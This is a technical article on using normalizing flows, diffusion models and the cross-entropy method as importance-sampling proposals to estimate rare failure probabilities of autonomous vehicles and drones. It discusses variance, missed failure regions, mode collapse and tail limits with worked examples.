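# Normalizing flows and generative scenario models as importance-sampling proposals for rare failures of autonomous systems

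## Estimating rare failures with a substitute distribution

Engineers who build an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, a drone or an aircraft's collision-avoidance computer, need to know how often it will fail in use. Tests on roads or in the air are slow and put people at risk, so engineers do much of this work in simulation. A computer draws a set of conditions at random, runs the system through them and records whether it failed. When the system is reliable, almost every run ends safely, and it takes an enormous number of runs to see a few failures. Importance sampling is a standard way to reduce that number. Engineers draw the conditions from a substitute distribution under which failures are common, then give each failure a weight that corrects for the substitution. The reduction depends on how well the substitute matches the failures. In recent years researchers have started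 to build substitutes from neural networks that model probability distributions, chiefly normalizing flows and diffusion models.

### Failure probability and plain Monte Carlo

Let x stand for everything random in one simulated run: the wind, the sensor noise, the starting positions and habits of other drivers. The nominal distribution, with density p(x), describes how often each x comes up in the system's intended use. A safety score f(x) measures how close the run came to disaster, with low values meaning danger. For a car, a common score is the smallest time-to-collision during the run, the time left before an impact if everyone kept going as they were. A run counts as a failure when its score falls to a threshold γ or below, and the failure probability is

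P_F = ∫ 1{f(x) ≤ γ} p(x) dx,

where the indicator 1{…} equals one for a failure and zero otherwise. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, put the typical range for reliability problems at 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹ or lower.

Plain Monte Carlo draws N conditions from p and reports the fraction that fail. Each run is a coin toss with probability P_F of failure, so the fraction has mean P_F and variance P_F(1 − P_F)/N. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, which Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, use as the measure of relative error:

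δ = √((1 − P_F) / (N P_F)).

Solving for N gives N = (1 − P_F)/(P_F δ²). With P_F = 10⁻⁶ and a desired error of 10%, N is about 10⁸ runs. At one second per run, a single processor would need more than three years. Those runs would contain about 100 failures, and the accuracy depends on the number of failures because a count of 100 fluctuates by about 10, or 10%.

### Importance weights and the ideal proposal

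Importance sampling starts from a small piece of algebra. Take any other density q(x), the proposal, and multiply and divide by it inside the integral:

P_F = ∫ 1{f(x) ≤ γ} [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

The right-hand side is now an average over q. Engineers can therefore draw x₁, …, x_N from q and compute

P̂_F = (1/N) Σ 1{f(xᵢ) ≤ γ} p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. A condition that q produces a thousand times as often as p gets a weight of 1/1000. As long as q is positive wherever failures can occur, the estimate is correct on average, and the choice of q affects only how widely the estimates scatter.

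Suppose, as a toy example, that a drone meets a single random gust x, which follows a standard normal distribution, and crashes when x is 4.75 or more. The failure probability is 1.02 × 10⁻⁶. If the proposal is the same bell curve centred on 4.75, half of all runs end in a crash. A crash at x = 5 then has a weight of about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, and one at the threshold about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling with this proposal gives a 10% error after about 540 runs, whereas plain Monte Carlo requires close to 100 million.

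What error remains comes from the safe half of the runs and from the spread in the weights. Both vanish for one particular proposal, the nominal distribution restricted to the failures and rescaled:

q_opt(x) = 1{f(x) ≤ γ} p(x) / P_F.

Every draw from q_opt is a failure, and every weight equals P_F. The estimator therefore has zero variance and a single sample suffices, as De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005) point out in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*. Engineers cannot write this density down because its denominator is P_F, the quantity they are trying to estimate. The numerator is also hard to evaluate, because the only way to learn whether a given x belongs to the failure set is to run the simulator on it. All practical methods approximate q_opt with a distribution that is easy to sample from and whose density can be computed.

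### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method searches a family of simple distributions, usually Gaussians, for the member closest to q_opt. It measures closeness with the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q_opt(x)/q(x)) over draws from q_opt. This average is large when q is very small in regions where failures are common, so it penalises proposals that miss failures. Minimising it amounts to a maximum-likelihood fit to weighted failure samples, which for a Gaussian gives their weighted mean and covariance.

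At first, though, there are no failures to fit. If every sample is safe, the estimate is zero and the search may never converge on a good proposal (*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2020). The method avoids this problem by using temporary, easier thresholds. One round goes as follows.

1. Draw, say, 1,000 conditions from the current proposal (in the first round, the nominal distribution) and simulate each one.
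2. Rank the runs by safety score and keep the most dangerous tenth, the "elite" samples. The score at the cut-off becomes the temporary threshold, unless it already lies beyond γ, in which case γ takes its place.
3. Give each elite sample the weight p(x)/q(x), where q is the current proposal.
4. Move the Gaussian to the weighted mean and covariance of the elite samples.

For the drone, the first round keeps gusts above about 1.28 and fits a Gaussian to them, with a mean of 1.76 and a standard deviation of 0.41. In the second round, the threshold rises to about 2.28 and the mean to roughly 2.6. The rounds continue until the threshold reaches 4.75, and then a larger sample from the last proposal gives the estimate.

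De Boer and colleagues work through an example that uses exponential distributions instead of Gaussians. They estimate the probability that the shortest route through a small network with five random link lengths is longer than 2. They used five rounds of 1,000 samples to find the proposal, then drew a final 100,000 samples and estimated the probability as 1.34 × 10⁻⁵, with a relative error of 3%. Plain Monte Carlo needed 100 million samples and roughly 2,000 times as much computing time to reach the same accuracy.

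That network had five random inputs and a single way to fail. Gaussians do much worse when the failures have a complicated shape, since a Gaussian has a single symmetric peak. If the drone crashes in gusts of strength 4 or more from either side, the best-fitting single Gaussian is centered at zero with a standard deviation of 4.2. Its peak is then at no wind, the safest condition, and two thirds of its samples fall in the harmless range between the two failure regions. Kruse and colleagues illustrate the same waste with a proposal that places many of its samples between two groups of failures. A curved failure region causes a similar problem because an ellipse wide enough to cover a crescent also covers the hollow inside it.

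Mixtures of Gaussians help, but the user has to choose the number of components in advance, and a strongly curved region may need many of them. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, also note that the basic method discards every run outside the elite set, and that the computation becomes numerically unstable in high dimension because samples from Gaussian proposals concentrate in a thin shell. With 100 inputs, for example, nearly all samples from a standard Gaussian lie about 10 units from the centre. An improved version replaces the hard cut-off with a smooth one that sharpens from round to round, so that all runs contribute to the fit. Each smoothed distribution is an intermediate target between nominal conditions and failures. Gao and Karniadakis report that even this version slows down at very small probabilities and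 becomes less stable when there are several failure regions. Gabrié (2026), in *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling*, states that Gaussians and their mixtures usually fail in high dimension because they stay too far from the true target.

### Driving tests with a parametric proposal

In 2018, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues made the best-known early attempt to apply the cross-entropy method to a complete driving system, in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They simulated about two kilometres of the I-80 highway in California, with one car under test and five others around it. They modelled the other drivers with neural networks trained to imitate recorded traffic. The random inputs were the vehicles' starting positions, headings and speeds, plus 404 network weights that set how the surrounding cars drove. The safety score was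 the minimum time-to-collision.

With about 500 inputs, importance weights become unreliable because each is a ratio of products with hundreds of factors. O'Kelly and colleagues kept the ratios under control by severely restricting the proposal. Positions, headings and speeds followed Beta distributions with parameters between 1.5 and 7. The 404 driver weights followed a Gaussian with a fixed covariance and a mean that could move by at most 0.01 in each coordinate. Even within these limits, the search found a recognisable kind of danger, in which the other cars boxed in the test car and the cars behind it were 20% faster.

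The table gives the estimates for a car that steered mainly by lidar (laser ranging), in units of 10⁻⁶ and with standard errors.

| Time-to-collision threshold | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Plain, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 100 ± 31.6 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
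| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

At the rarest threshold, the standard error fell from 14.1 to 8.9, and plain Monte Carlo would need about 2.5 times as many runs to match that. At 0.19 the gain was slight, and the estimate was about 2.5 standard errors below the one from the long plain Monte Carlo run. The 100,000 runs also exclude the search for the proposal, which took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs each. For a second car, which drove from camera images, the search took only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs each, and the proposal produced up to 18 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling.

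O'Kelly and colleagues report that their method produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as plain sampling across their experiments. That is useful, but far below the factors of a thousand or more in textbook examples. They left rare-event methods that scale better with dimension to future work, and more flexible proposals are one candidate.

### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network T that turns simple noise u, usually standard Gaussian, into a sample x = T(u). The space of the noise is the latent space. Invertibility matters because it gives the exact density of every sample, and without that density there is no importance weight. The standard review, by Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, states the change-of-variables formula:

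q(x) = p_u(u) / |det J_T(u)|, where u = T⁻¹(x).

Here p_u is the density of the noise and J_T is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of T. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which T scales a small volume around u. The probability in that volume stays the same, so if T makes the volume four times larger, the density drops to a quarter.

In one dimension, the determinant is the slope of the map. Take T(u) = u + u³, which always increases and so has an inverse. The noise value u = 1 maps to x = 2, and the slope there is 1 + 3 = 4. The standard normal density at 1 is 0.242, so the flow's density at x = 2 is 0.242/4 = 0.0605. The noise falls between 1.00 and 1.01 with probability 0.0024, and T stretches that interval to run from 2.00 to about 2.04, which confirms a density close to 0.06. If the nominal distribution is also standard normal, its density at x = 2 is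 0.054, and the importance weight is 0.054/0.0605, or 0.89. The two distributions differ much more in the tails. A standard normal variable essentially never exceeds 30, but this flow does so whenever u exceeds 3, about once in 740 draws.

With hundreds of inputs, a general determinant is expensive and a general neural network has no usable inverse. Coupling layers solve both problems. A coupling layer splits the inputs into two groups, A and B, leaves group A alone, and uses it to decide how to scale and shift group B. In the variant called Real NVP, as set out in *Flow Plugin Network for conditional generation* (2021), the layer computes

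x_A = u_A,

x_B = u_B · exp(s(u_A)) + t(u_A),

where s and t are ordinary neural networks of any complexity. To invert the layer, a program reads off u_A, which has not changed, evaluates s and t again, subtracts the shift and divides by the scale. It never has to invert s or t. The Jacobian is triangular, so its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, which here equals exp of the sum of the outputs of s.

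A two-input example shows why this suits curved failure regions. With s = 0 and t(u_A) = u_A², the layer adds the square of the first coordinate to the second. This bends a round Gaussian cloud into a crescent along a parabola, a shape no single Gaussian can take. The noise point (2, 0) moves to (2, 4) and keeps its density of 0.0215, because the layer shifts points without stretching the space.

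A single coupling layer is limited because it leaves half of its inputs unchanged. Practical flows stack many layers and shuffle the coordinates between them, and the layers' log-determinants add up to the log-determinant of the whole flow. Papamakarios and colleagues show that, in principle, a flow can represent any well-behaved density that is positive everywhere. A flow can also approximate a density with two separate clumps, although a continuous map of one Gaussian leaves a thin bridge of probability between them.

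A flow's flexibility makes it harder to fit. Unlike a Gaussian, it has no formula for the best parameters, so a program improves them step by step along a gradient. If samples from the target are available, the program can minimise the forward KL divergence, which again means maximum likelihood. If it can evaluate the target density but cannot sample from it, it usually minimises the reverse KL divergence, the average of log(q(x)/q_opt(x)) over the flow's own samples. This divergence grows when the flow puts samples where the target has little probability. For rare failures, neither method works at first. The engineers have no failures to learn from, and q_opt is zero at nearly every point that an untrained flow produces, so the reverse divergence is infinite. Flow methods therefore need something like the temporary thresholds of the cross-entropy method to get started.

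### Diffusion models

A diffusion model also turns noise into samples, but gradually. Training adds Gaussian noise to real examples in small steps until only noise remains. A neural network learns to estimate the score at each noise level. The score is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy examples, and it points towards where they are more concentrated. To generate a sample, the program starts with pure noise and uses the estimated score to remove it in many small steps, usually adding a little fresh randomness at each. The network does not have to be invertible or have an easily computed Jacobian determinant, so designers can use much more expressive architectures than coupling layers allow.

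The density q(x) of a diffusion model is hard to compute because many random denoising paths can end at the same x, and q(x) adds up all of them. The usual solution is to replace the random process with a deterministic one, the probability-flow equation, which passes through the same distributions if the score is exact. Its log-density changes along the path at a rate equal to minus the divergence of the velocity field, a measure of how fast nearby points spread apart, so a program can recover log q(x) by adding up the divergence over the whole path. Exact evaluation takes one backward pass through the network per input dimension at every step, so with 500 inputs and 100 steps, a single importance weight takes 50,000 passes. *StAD* (Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues, 2026) puts the computation needed for the divergence at order D² for D dimensions, or order D with a noisy randomised estimate.

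Noise in log q biases the weights even if it averages to zero, because the weight depends on log q exponentially. If the error in log q is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, the weights are 13% too large on average, and with a standard deviation of 1 they are 65% too large. Gabrié also notes that the formula gives the density of the deterministic process, which only approximates that of the random sampler. Correct weights therefore require drawing the samples with the deterministic process too. Newer methods reduce the computation needed. Jagwani and colleagues train a second network to predict the divergence directly, which removes the random noise but may introduce some prediction error. They also cite other 2026 work on generators that need only a few steps and have densities accurate enough for importance sampling.

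### A learned proposal and a learned nominal distribution

A neural density model can serve as either the proposal q, in the denominator of the weight, or the nominal distribution p, in the numerator. A badly trained model has very different consequences in the two cases.

Even if a flow used as q approximates q_opt poorly, the estimate converges on the right value because the program divides by the density it actually sampled from. Gabrié calls this a rather distinctive use of deep learning in scientific computing, since the unavoidable flaws of training need not bias the result. Those flaws instead increase the number of runs needed. In the gust example, making the proposal's standard deviation 10% too large raises the number of runs needed for a 10% error from about 540 to about 600. Convergence on the right value does require q to reach all the failures, because a region it never samples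 adds nothing to the sum.

An error in p gets no such correction. If engineers learn the nominal distribution from data and the learned version differs from reality, the estimate converges on the failure probability under the learned distribution, and its error bars shrink even though it is wrong. Suppose the real gusts have a standard deviation of 1.1 and the model gives 1.0. The true failure probability is then 7.9 × 10⁻⁶, nearly eight times the simulation's estimate, and more runs will not reveal the gap. Estimates of rare failures are especially vulnerable to this error because they depend on the far tail of p, where recorded data are scarcest. Computing the learned density more precisely does not correct the error. *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026) explains, for extreme weather, that the probability-flow calculation gives the density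 under the model's learned distribution, which may differ from the distribution of the data.

The 2018 highway study used both kinds of model. Its Beta and Gaussian proposals were q, and the imitation-trained drivers were part of p. The standard errors in the table measure the randomness of the simulation, not whether the simulated drivers behave like real ones. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is meaningful only to the extent that the nominal distribution can be estimated. They add that the search can still find dangerous scenarios efficiently when that distribution is somewhat wrong. This is true and useful to an engineer looking for faults to fix, but it does not make the estimated probability reliable.

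## What theory says a learned proposal can and cannot guarantee

Importance sampling estimates are provably correct on average under a weak condition on the proposal, which a badly trained flow satisfies as easily as a good one. Other theorems describe how much the estimates vary and which failures a training procedure tends to leave out, and these give engineers more reason for caution.

### Unbiasedness and a missed failure region

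The proposal density cancels wherever it is positive, so the estimator's average over draws from q is

E[P̂_F] = ∫ 1{f(x) ≤ γ} 1{q(x) > 0} p(x) dx.

The expected value of the importance-sampling estimate equals the true failure probability P_F if the proposal density q is positive wherever failures have positive density under the nominal distribution p. Otherwise, it is too low by the nominal probability of the failures that q cannot produce. *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) states a stricter condition, that q should be positive wherever p is, but q can omit safe scenarios because they contribute nothing to the estimate. A flow that maps Gaussian noise onto the whole space has positive density everywhere, so it meets both conditions before any training.

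A proposal can give a failure region positive probability and still be very unlikely to sample it in a realistic number of runs. Suppose a system fails in two separate regions. Region A has a nominal probability of 8 × 10⁻⁶ and region B 2 × 10⁻⁶, so P_F is 10⁻⁵. A trained proposal puts nearly all its samples in A, where it matches the failures well, and gives B a probability of only 10⁻⁵. The engineers have a budget of 2,000 runs.

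A sample in A has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻⁶, and a sample in B has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁵ = 0.2. The chance that none of the 2,000 samples lands in B is (1 − 10⁻⁵)²⁰⁰⁰, or 98%. The table lists the possible outcomes in units of 10⁻⁶, assuming the weights inside A have a standard deviation of half their mean.

| Samples in B | Probability | Estimate and reported standard error | Contribution to the average |
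|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.02% | 8.0 ± 0.1 | 7.84 |
| 1 | 1.96% | 108 ± 100 | 2.12 |
| 2 or more | 0.02% | 208 ± 141 or more | 0.04 |

The contributions add up to 10, so the estimator is unbiased. Yet almost every team that runs this experiment will report a figure 20% too low, with an error bar of about 1%. The few teams that hit B will report a figure eleven times too high. They may well discard the sample that hit B as an outlier, which would make the estimator biased.

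The true standard error over 2,000 runs is 14 × 10⁻⁶, more than a hundred times what most teams would compute from their own samples. Reducing it to 10% of P_F would take about 400,000 runs. Plain Monte Carlo would need ten million, so by the usual measure this is a good proposal, 25 times as efficient. Its estimate is misleading only because 2,000 runs are too few, and a team could not tell that from the runs themselves.

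### Capping the weights with a defensive mixture

A standard safeguard is to draw a fixed share ε of the runs from the nominal distribution. The proposal becomes

q_ε(x) = ε p(x) + (1 − ε) q(x).

Since q_ε is never smaller than ε p, no weight can exceed 1/ε. This also limits the single-sample second moment, the average squared contribution of one run:

∫ 1{f(x) ≤ γ} [p(x)/q_ε(x)] p(x) dx ≤ P_F/ε.

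The second moment for plain Monte Carlo is P_F, so a defensive mixture with ε = 0.1 needs at most about ten times as many runs as plain Monte Carlo, however bad q is. This bound rules out infinite variance but is very loose. For P_F = 10⁻⁵ and a desired relative error of 10%, the bound is 100 million runs.

The mixture does little to help find region B, because nominal conditions almost never lead to failure and it adds only a few hundred of them. With ε = 0.1, the probability of sampling B is 0.1 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ = 9.2 × 10⁻⁶, slightly less than before, and 98% of experiments still miss it. If q gave B zero probability, the mixture would sample it with probability 2 × 10⁻⁷, or about once in five million runs. A single hit would then have the maximum weight of 10 and push a 2,000-run estimate to 0.005, which is 500 times the true value.

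The safeguard can also reduce precision. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues tested it in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) on a two-dimensional problem with two failure regions and a failure probability of 4.79 × 10⁻⁶. With 100,000 samples per estimate, the defensive version (ε = 0.1) had a coefficient of variation of 7.5%, compared with 1.8% for a similar Gaussian mixture that had no nominal share but set a minimum width for each component.

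Helal and Elvira add a broad defensive distribution during training to explore poorly covered regions, but they compute the final estimate from the learned mixture alone. The 1/ε cap therefore does not apply to their final weights.

### When a close fit gives infinite variance

Without a cap, even a proposal that fits the failures closely can have infinite variance. Lorek and colleagues consider a standard normal variable that causes failure above 4, and fit both the mean and the variance of a Gaussian proposal. Minimising the forward KL divergence gave a mean of 4.23 and a variance of 0.047, because most failures lie just above the threshold. Minimising a smoothed version of the reverse divergence gave a variance of 0.43. Both proposals give an estimator with infinite variance. Its second moment is the integral of p²/q over the failures, where p is the original density and q is the proposal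 with variance σ². In the tail, p² falls like exp(−x²) and q like exp(−x²/2σ²), so the ratio grows without limit when σ² is below ½, as it is in both fits.

In one dimension, the infinite variance does less harm than one might expect. Under the forward fit, a value of 6 would have a weight of about 1.5 million, but the proposal produces values that large only about once in 10¹⁶ draws. Values above 5 account for less than 1% of the failure probability. A typical estimate is therefore slightly low, and its error bar does not reflect the infinite variance. This is a mild form of the missed-region problem, with the far tail in place of region B.

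The collapse can be much worse for mixtures with many inputs. Lorek and colleagues tested mixtures on seven benchmark problems with 2 to 100 inputs. On five of them, mixtures without a minimum width gave a zero or non-finite estimate in at least 19 of 20 runs. The researchers then required every component's covariance to exceed half the nominal covariance, which they prove guarantees finite variance when the nominal distribution is Gaussian. None of the constrained mixtures failed this way.

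A finite variance can still be large. On two of the problems, one constrained method gave estimates that varied substantially between random seeds. The proof also does not cover normalizing flows, so a mixture refined with a flow has no guarantee of finite variance. When Lorek and colleagues refined their mixtures this way, the best refined version had a lower coefficient of variation than the best guaranteed mixture on six of the seven problems.

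### What the two KL divergences reward

Whether training leaves out a region depends partly on the loss. The forward KL divergence is an average over the failures:

KL(q_opt‖q) = constant − (1/P_F) ∫ 1{f(x) ≤ γ} p(x) log q(x) dx.

If a region holds a fraction w of the failure probability and q gives it a share s, its contribution to the divergence includes the term w log(w/s), which goes to infinity as s goes to zero. In the two-region example, w is 0.2 and s is 10⁻⁵, and the total divergence is about 1.8, compared with zero for a perfect fit.

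However, cutting B's share by another factor of ten, to 10⁻⁶, adds only 0.46 to the forward divergence but multiplies the number of runs needed by about ten. A proposal can therefore have a modest forward divergence and still give a very poor estimate, because the variance depends on the weights themselves and the divergence only on their logarithms.

The reverse KL divergence, KL(q‖q_opt), averages over the proposal's own samples instead. If a proposal misses a region containing a fraction w of the failures but otherwise matches their distribution exactly, its reverse divergence is −log(1 − w). That is 0.22 for region B, 0.69 for a region with half of all failures and 0.01 for a region with 1%. Samples in safe regions increase the divergence much more. They make the exact divergence infinite, so training methods replace the hard boundary with a steep slope to keep it finite. If 5% of the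 samples fall where the smoothed target is lower than q by a factor of e²⁰, they add about 1 to the divergence.

A simple proposal therefore has to either span separate failure regions or fit one of them. In the example of the drone that crashes in gusts of 4 or more from either side, minimizing the forward divergence gave a Gaussian wide enough to span both failure regions. Such a Gaussian puts two thirds of its samples in gusts too weak to cause a crash. If the Gaussian covers only one side, the reverse divergence is 0.69 plus the misfit within that side. Minimizing the reverse divergence therefore tends to produce a proposal that covers one failure region and misses the other.

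In principle, this choice does not arise for a flow flexible enough to represent both regions, because both divergences reach zero only at q = q_opt. In practice, a program estimates the reverse divergence from the flow's current samples, and if none of them falls near B, the estimated loss and its gradient contain no information about B. *Mitigating mode collapse in normalizing flows by annealing with an adaptive schedule* (2025) adds that the loss is high where q greatly exceeds the target, so training tends not to extend the flow's tails into the empty space where they might reach another region.

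The forward divergence has a similar weakness when it is estimated from samples. Nobody can sample from q_opt, so the estimate uses weighted failures from an earlier proposal. If that proposal never reached B, the sum has no term for B, and the estimate leaves out the infinite penalty for missing it. Lorek and colleagues therefore run a separate search for failures before any weighted fitting, moving the mixture outwards through easier thresholds. They acknowledge that this search can also miss regions.

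### Mode collapse in trained flows

Researchers who use flows in physics and statistics call the loss of a region mode collapse, where a mode is a separate peak of the target distribution. Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié (2026), in *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse*, analysed a case simple enough to treat exactly. The target was two Gaussian clumps in 512 dimensions, holding 80% and 20% of the probability, with each centre 3 standard deviations from the origin. The proposal was also two Gaussians, with equal weights and adjustable centres and widths, so it could have placed one on each clump. Under reverse-KL training, both moved to the heavier clump, even when they started wide enough to cover both clumps.

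Their analysis explains why. Once the two Gaussians are narrow compared with the distance between the clumps, they stop affecting each other, and each moves to the clump on its side of a dividing line that lies closer to the lighter clump. In high dimensions, a random starting position is nearly at right angles to the axis joining the clumps, so both Gaussians start close to the midpoint, usually on the heavier clump's side. Their formulas imply that, with these settings, a given Gaussian starts on the lighter clump's side about 4% of the time.

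Annealing prevented the collapse. Fogliani and colleagues raised the target density to a power β below 1, which flattens it and joins the clumps, and then gradually increased β to 1. While the target is flat, the part of the loss that rewards spread pushes the two Gaussians apart, and each then settles on a different clump. If training starts with too little flattening, the Gaussians have no time to separate. Starting with too much flattening over the same duration makes β rise too fast and the collapse returns, so they recommend lengthening the schedule whenever the starting target is made flatter.

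They then replaced the pair of Gaussians with a Real NVP flow of eight coupling layers, in 128 dimensions, and trained it 200 times at each setting. The pattern was the same, and without annealing the flow always collapsed, so a more flexible network alone does not prevent collapse. A target with five clumps gave similar results. However, all of these targets were mixtures of identical round Gaussians, which are much more regular than the failures of a vehicle.

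For rare failures, easier thresholds can replace flattening, and Gao and colleagues train a flow with a reverse-KL loss through a series of these intermediate targets. This works only if the intermediate targets lead to every failure region. Gabrié points out that annealing fails in physical systems with an abrupt phase transition, where the earlier distributions contain little information about the final one. An autonomous system could have the same problem. If a software fault occurs only for one narrow combination of inputs, and the safety score looks normal everywhere around it, no sequence of thresholds will lead the samples to the fault.

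### Thin bridges between failure regions

A flow that reaches two separate regions has to map noise from a single connected region into both, but a continuous invertible map cannot split that region in two. Cornish, Caterini and colleagues (2019) proved the original theorem in *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows*. If the noise occupies one connected piece and the target two, a sequence of flows can approach the target only if their bi-Lipschitz constants, the largest factors by which they stretch or compress distances, grow without limit. A corollary covers targets whose density is positive everywhere but concentrated in separate pieces.

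Under the theorem, most kinds of flow can still, in principle, come arbitrarily close to a target in two pieces, because their constant has no fixed upper limit. Residual flows, which restrict the stretching in each layer, do have such a limit. In two-dimensional tests by Cornish and colleagues, a ten-layer residual flow put a visible amount of probability outside the target, and a 100-layer version put less there.

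Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, calculated how steep the map must be. For two equal Gaussian clumps with standard deviation σ and centres a distance D apart, the largest stretch is at least

σ exp(D²/8σ²).

With D = 8 and σ = 1, the bound is about 3,000. With σ = 0.5, it is about 4 × 10¹³. An 80/20 split between the clumps lowers it by only 30%. Narrow, distant failure regions therefore require a steeper map than any trained network is likely to learn, so some samples fall between the regions. The general inequality implies that if two regions of equal weight lie 8 units apart and the map stretches distances by at most a factor of 100, at least 3% of the samples fall in the gap.

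How much samples on the bridge matter depends on the use. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) notes that in physics they can represent forbidden states, such as a particle inside a barrier. In a failure estimate, they are safe runs, which count as zero. A bridge with 3% of the samples raises the number of runs by about 3%, which is trivial compared with the harm of dropping a region.

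Steepness is the greater danger because a map that stretches distances 3,000-fold also multiplies rounding errors by 3,000. Cornish and colleagues cite work by Behrmann and others in which flows that were invertible in theory became impossible to invert on a computer, which puts the computed densities in doubt. Any error in q(x) carries over into the weight, and more runs will not remove it. For failure estimation, it is probably better to limit the steepness and accept a few wasted runs on the bridge.

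The steepness comes from the task, not from any one network design. In *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models*, Tam, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved a version that assumes no overall limit on the stretching. Any locally well-behaved map from Gaussian noise to two separated clumps must have large derivatives at the noise points that land between them, and the average of any higher power of the derivative grows without limit as the gap empties. A flow may also omit one clump completely instead of forming a bridge, as happened in one of their experiments with a flow trained on two Gaussian clumps.

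There are several ways to ease the problem, each with a drawback for importance sampling:

- Cornish and colleagues add a random variable that switches between many invertible maps. This removes the topological limit, but the density becomes an integral with no closed form, so the exact weights are lost.
- Tam and colleagues first apply a fixed, invertible change of coordinates that brings the clumps closer together. The density remains exact, but they choose the change before training, which presupposes some idea of where the clumps are.
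- Diffusion models build up the stretching over many small steps. Salmona and colleagues found that they could reproduce separate clumps while the network itself stayed fairly smooth. Their densities, however, are expensive to compute.

### Light tails and unbounded weights

The second limit of flows concerns extreme values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the average of exp(λ|x|) is infinite for every λ > 0. Student's t distribution is heavy-tailed, and a Gaussian is light-tailed. Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019) proved in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* that a Lipschitz map, which stretches distances by at most a fixed factor L, cannot turn light-tailed noise into a heavy-tailed distribution. Such a map T satisfies |T(u)| ≤ |T(0)| + L|u|, so the average of exp(λ|T(u)|) is at most a constant times the average of exp(λL|u|), which is finite for Gaussian noise. This limit does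 not apply to the map u + u³ from the earlier example, because its slope grows without bound.

Jaini and colleagues show that Real NVP and several other popular flows, as originally implemented, cannot produce tails heavier than those of their noise. In one test, the noise had a tail coefficient of 0.15 and the target 0.81, with larger values meaning heavier tails. After training, the flow's coefficient was still 0.15.

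The importance weight p/q therefore has no upper limit when the nominal distribution is heavy-tailed. Suppose a sensor error follows Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and causes failure when it exceeds 10, which has a probability of about 0.001. Errors above 30 make up nearly 4% of all failures, but a sensible-looking Gaussian proposal with mean 12 and standard deviation 3 produces them only about once in a billion draws. An error of exactly 30 would have a weight of 2,000. Almost every estimate will be about 4% too low.

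One remedy is heavier-tailed noise. Jaini and colleagues use a Student's t distribution and learn its tail weight along with the flow. This works less well when the inputs have different tails. *Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows* (2022) proves that if the noise has equally heavy tails in all directions, so does the output of a Lipschitz flow. *Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing Flows with Component-Wise Tail Adaptation for Variational Inference* (2025) adds that even if each coordinate of the noise has its own tail weight, the differences are lost once the flow's layers mix the coordinates. For a drone with heavy-tailed sensor error and light-tailed wind, the proposal could then waste runs on impossible winds.

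The other remedy is to include a transformation that is not Lipschitz, as *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) does. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (Pachebat, 2026) applies a simple version to flow matching, which learns a velocity field that carries noise to data. The method replaces each value x with sign(x) log(1 + |x|), trains the model on the result, and reverses the transformation afterwards. Over 2,880 benchmark runs, it was the only method tested that never diverged severely.

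Taking the logarithm also helps with the sensor error. A Gaussian for log(1 + x) with mean 2.6 and standard deviation 0.4 produces errors above 30 about once in 54 draws. The weights still grow without limit, though only much further out, because the logarithm turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, and a Lipschitz map of Gaussian noise has a tail that eventually falls faster than any exponential. A defensive mixture caps the weights, and it is more useful here than it was for region B because it removes the risk of infinite variance from the far tail.

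Many engineering problems can be set up without heavy tails. Gao and colleagues note that transforming the inputs before training can make the nominal distribution standard Gaussian. The requirement then reduces to the threshold of ½ from the Gaussian example. In one dimension, the slope of the flow in the tail must be greater than about 0.71, the square root of ½. Standard training does not enforce this, and a flow that fits tightly packed failures can easily have a smaller slope.

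### What remains unknown about a particular network

Approximation theorems show that some flow comes close to almost any target, but not that a given training run found such a flow. The training loss cannot show this either. For a proposal q that produces only failures, the computable reverse-KL loss is the average of log(q/p), which equals KL(q‖q_opt) − log P_F. The lowest possible loss is therefore −log P_F, so we cannot tell how close a run came to it without knowing P_F, the failure probability we are trying to estimate.

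In the two-region example, a flow that matches A perfectly but assigns no probability to B reaches a loss of log(1/(8 × 10⁻⁶)), or 11.74. A flow that covered both regions would reach 11.51. But if B did not exist, 11.74 would be the best possible loss. An engineer who sees the loss level off at 11.74 therefore cannot tell whether the flow has missed a region or covered them all.

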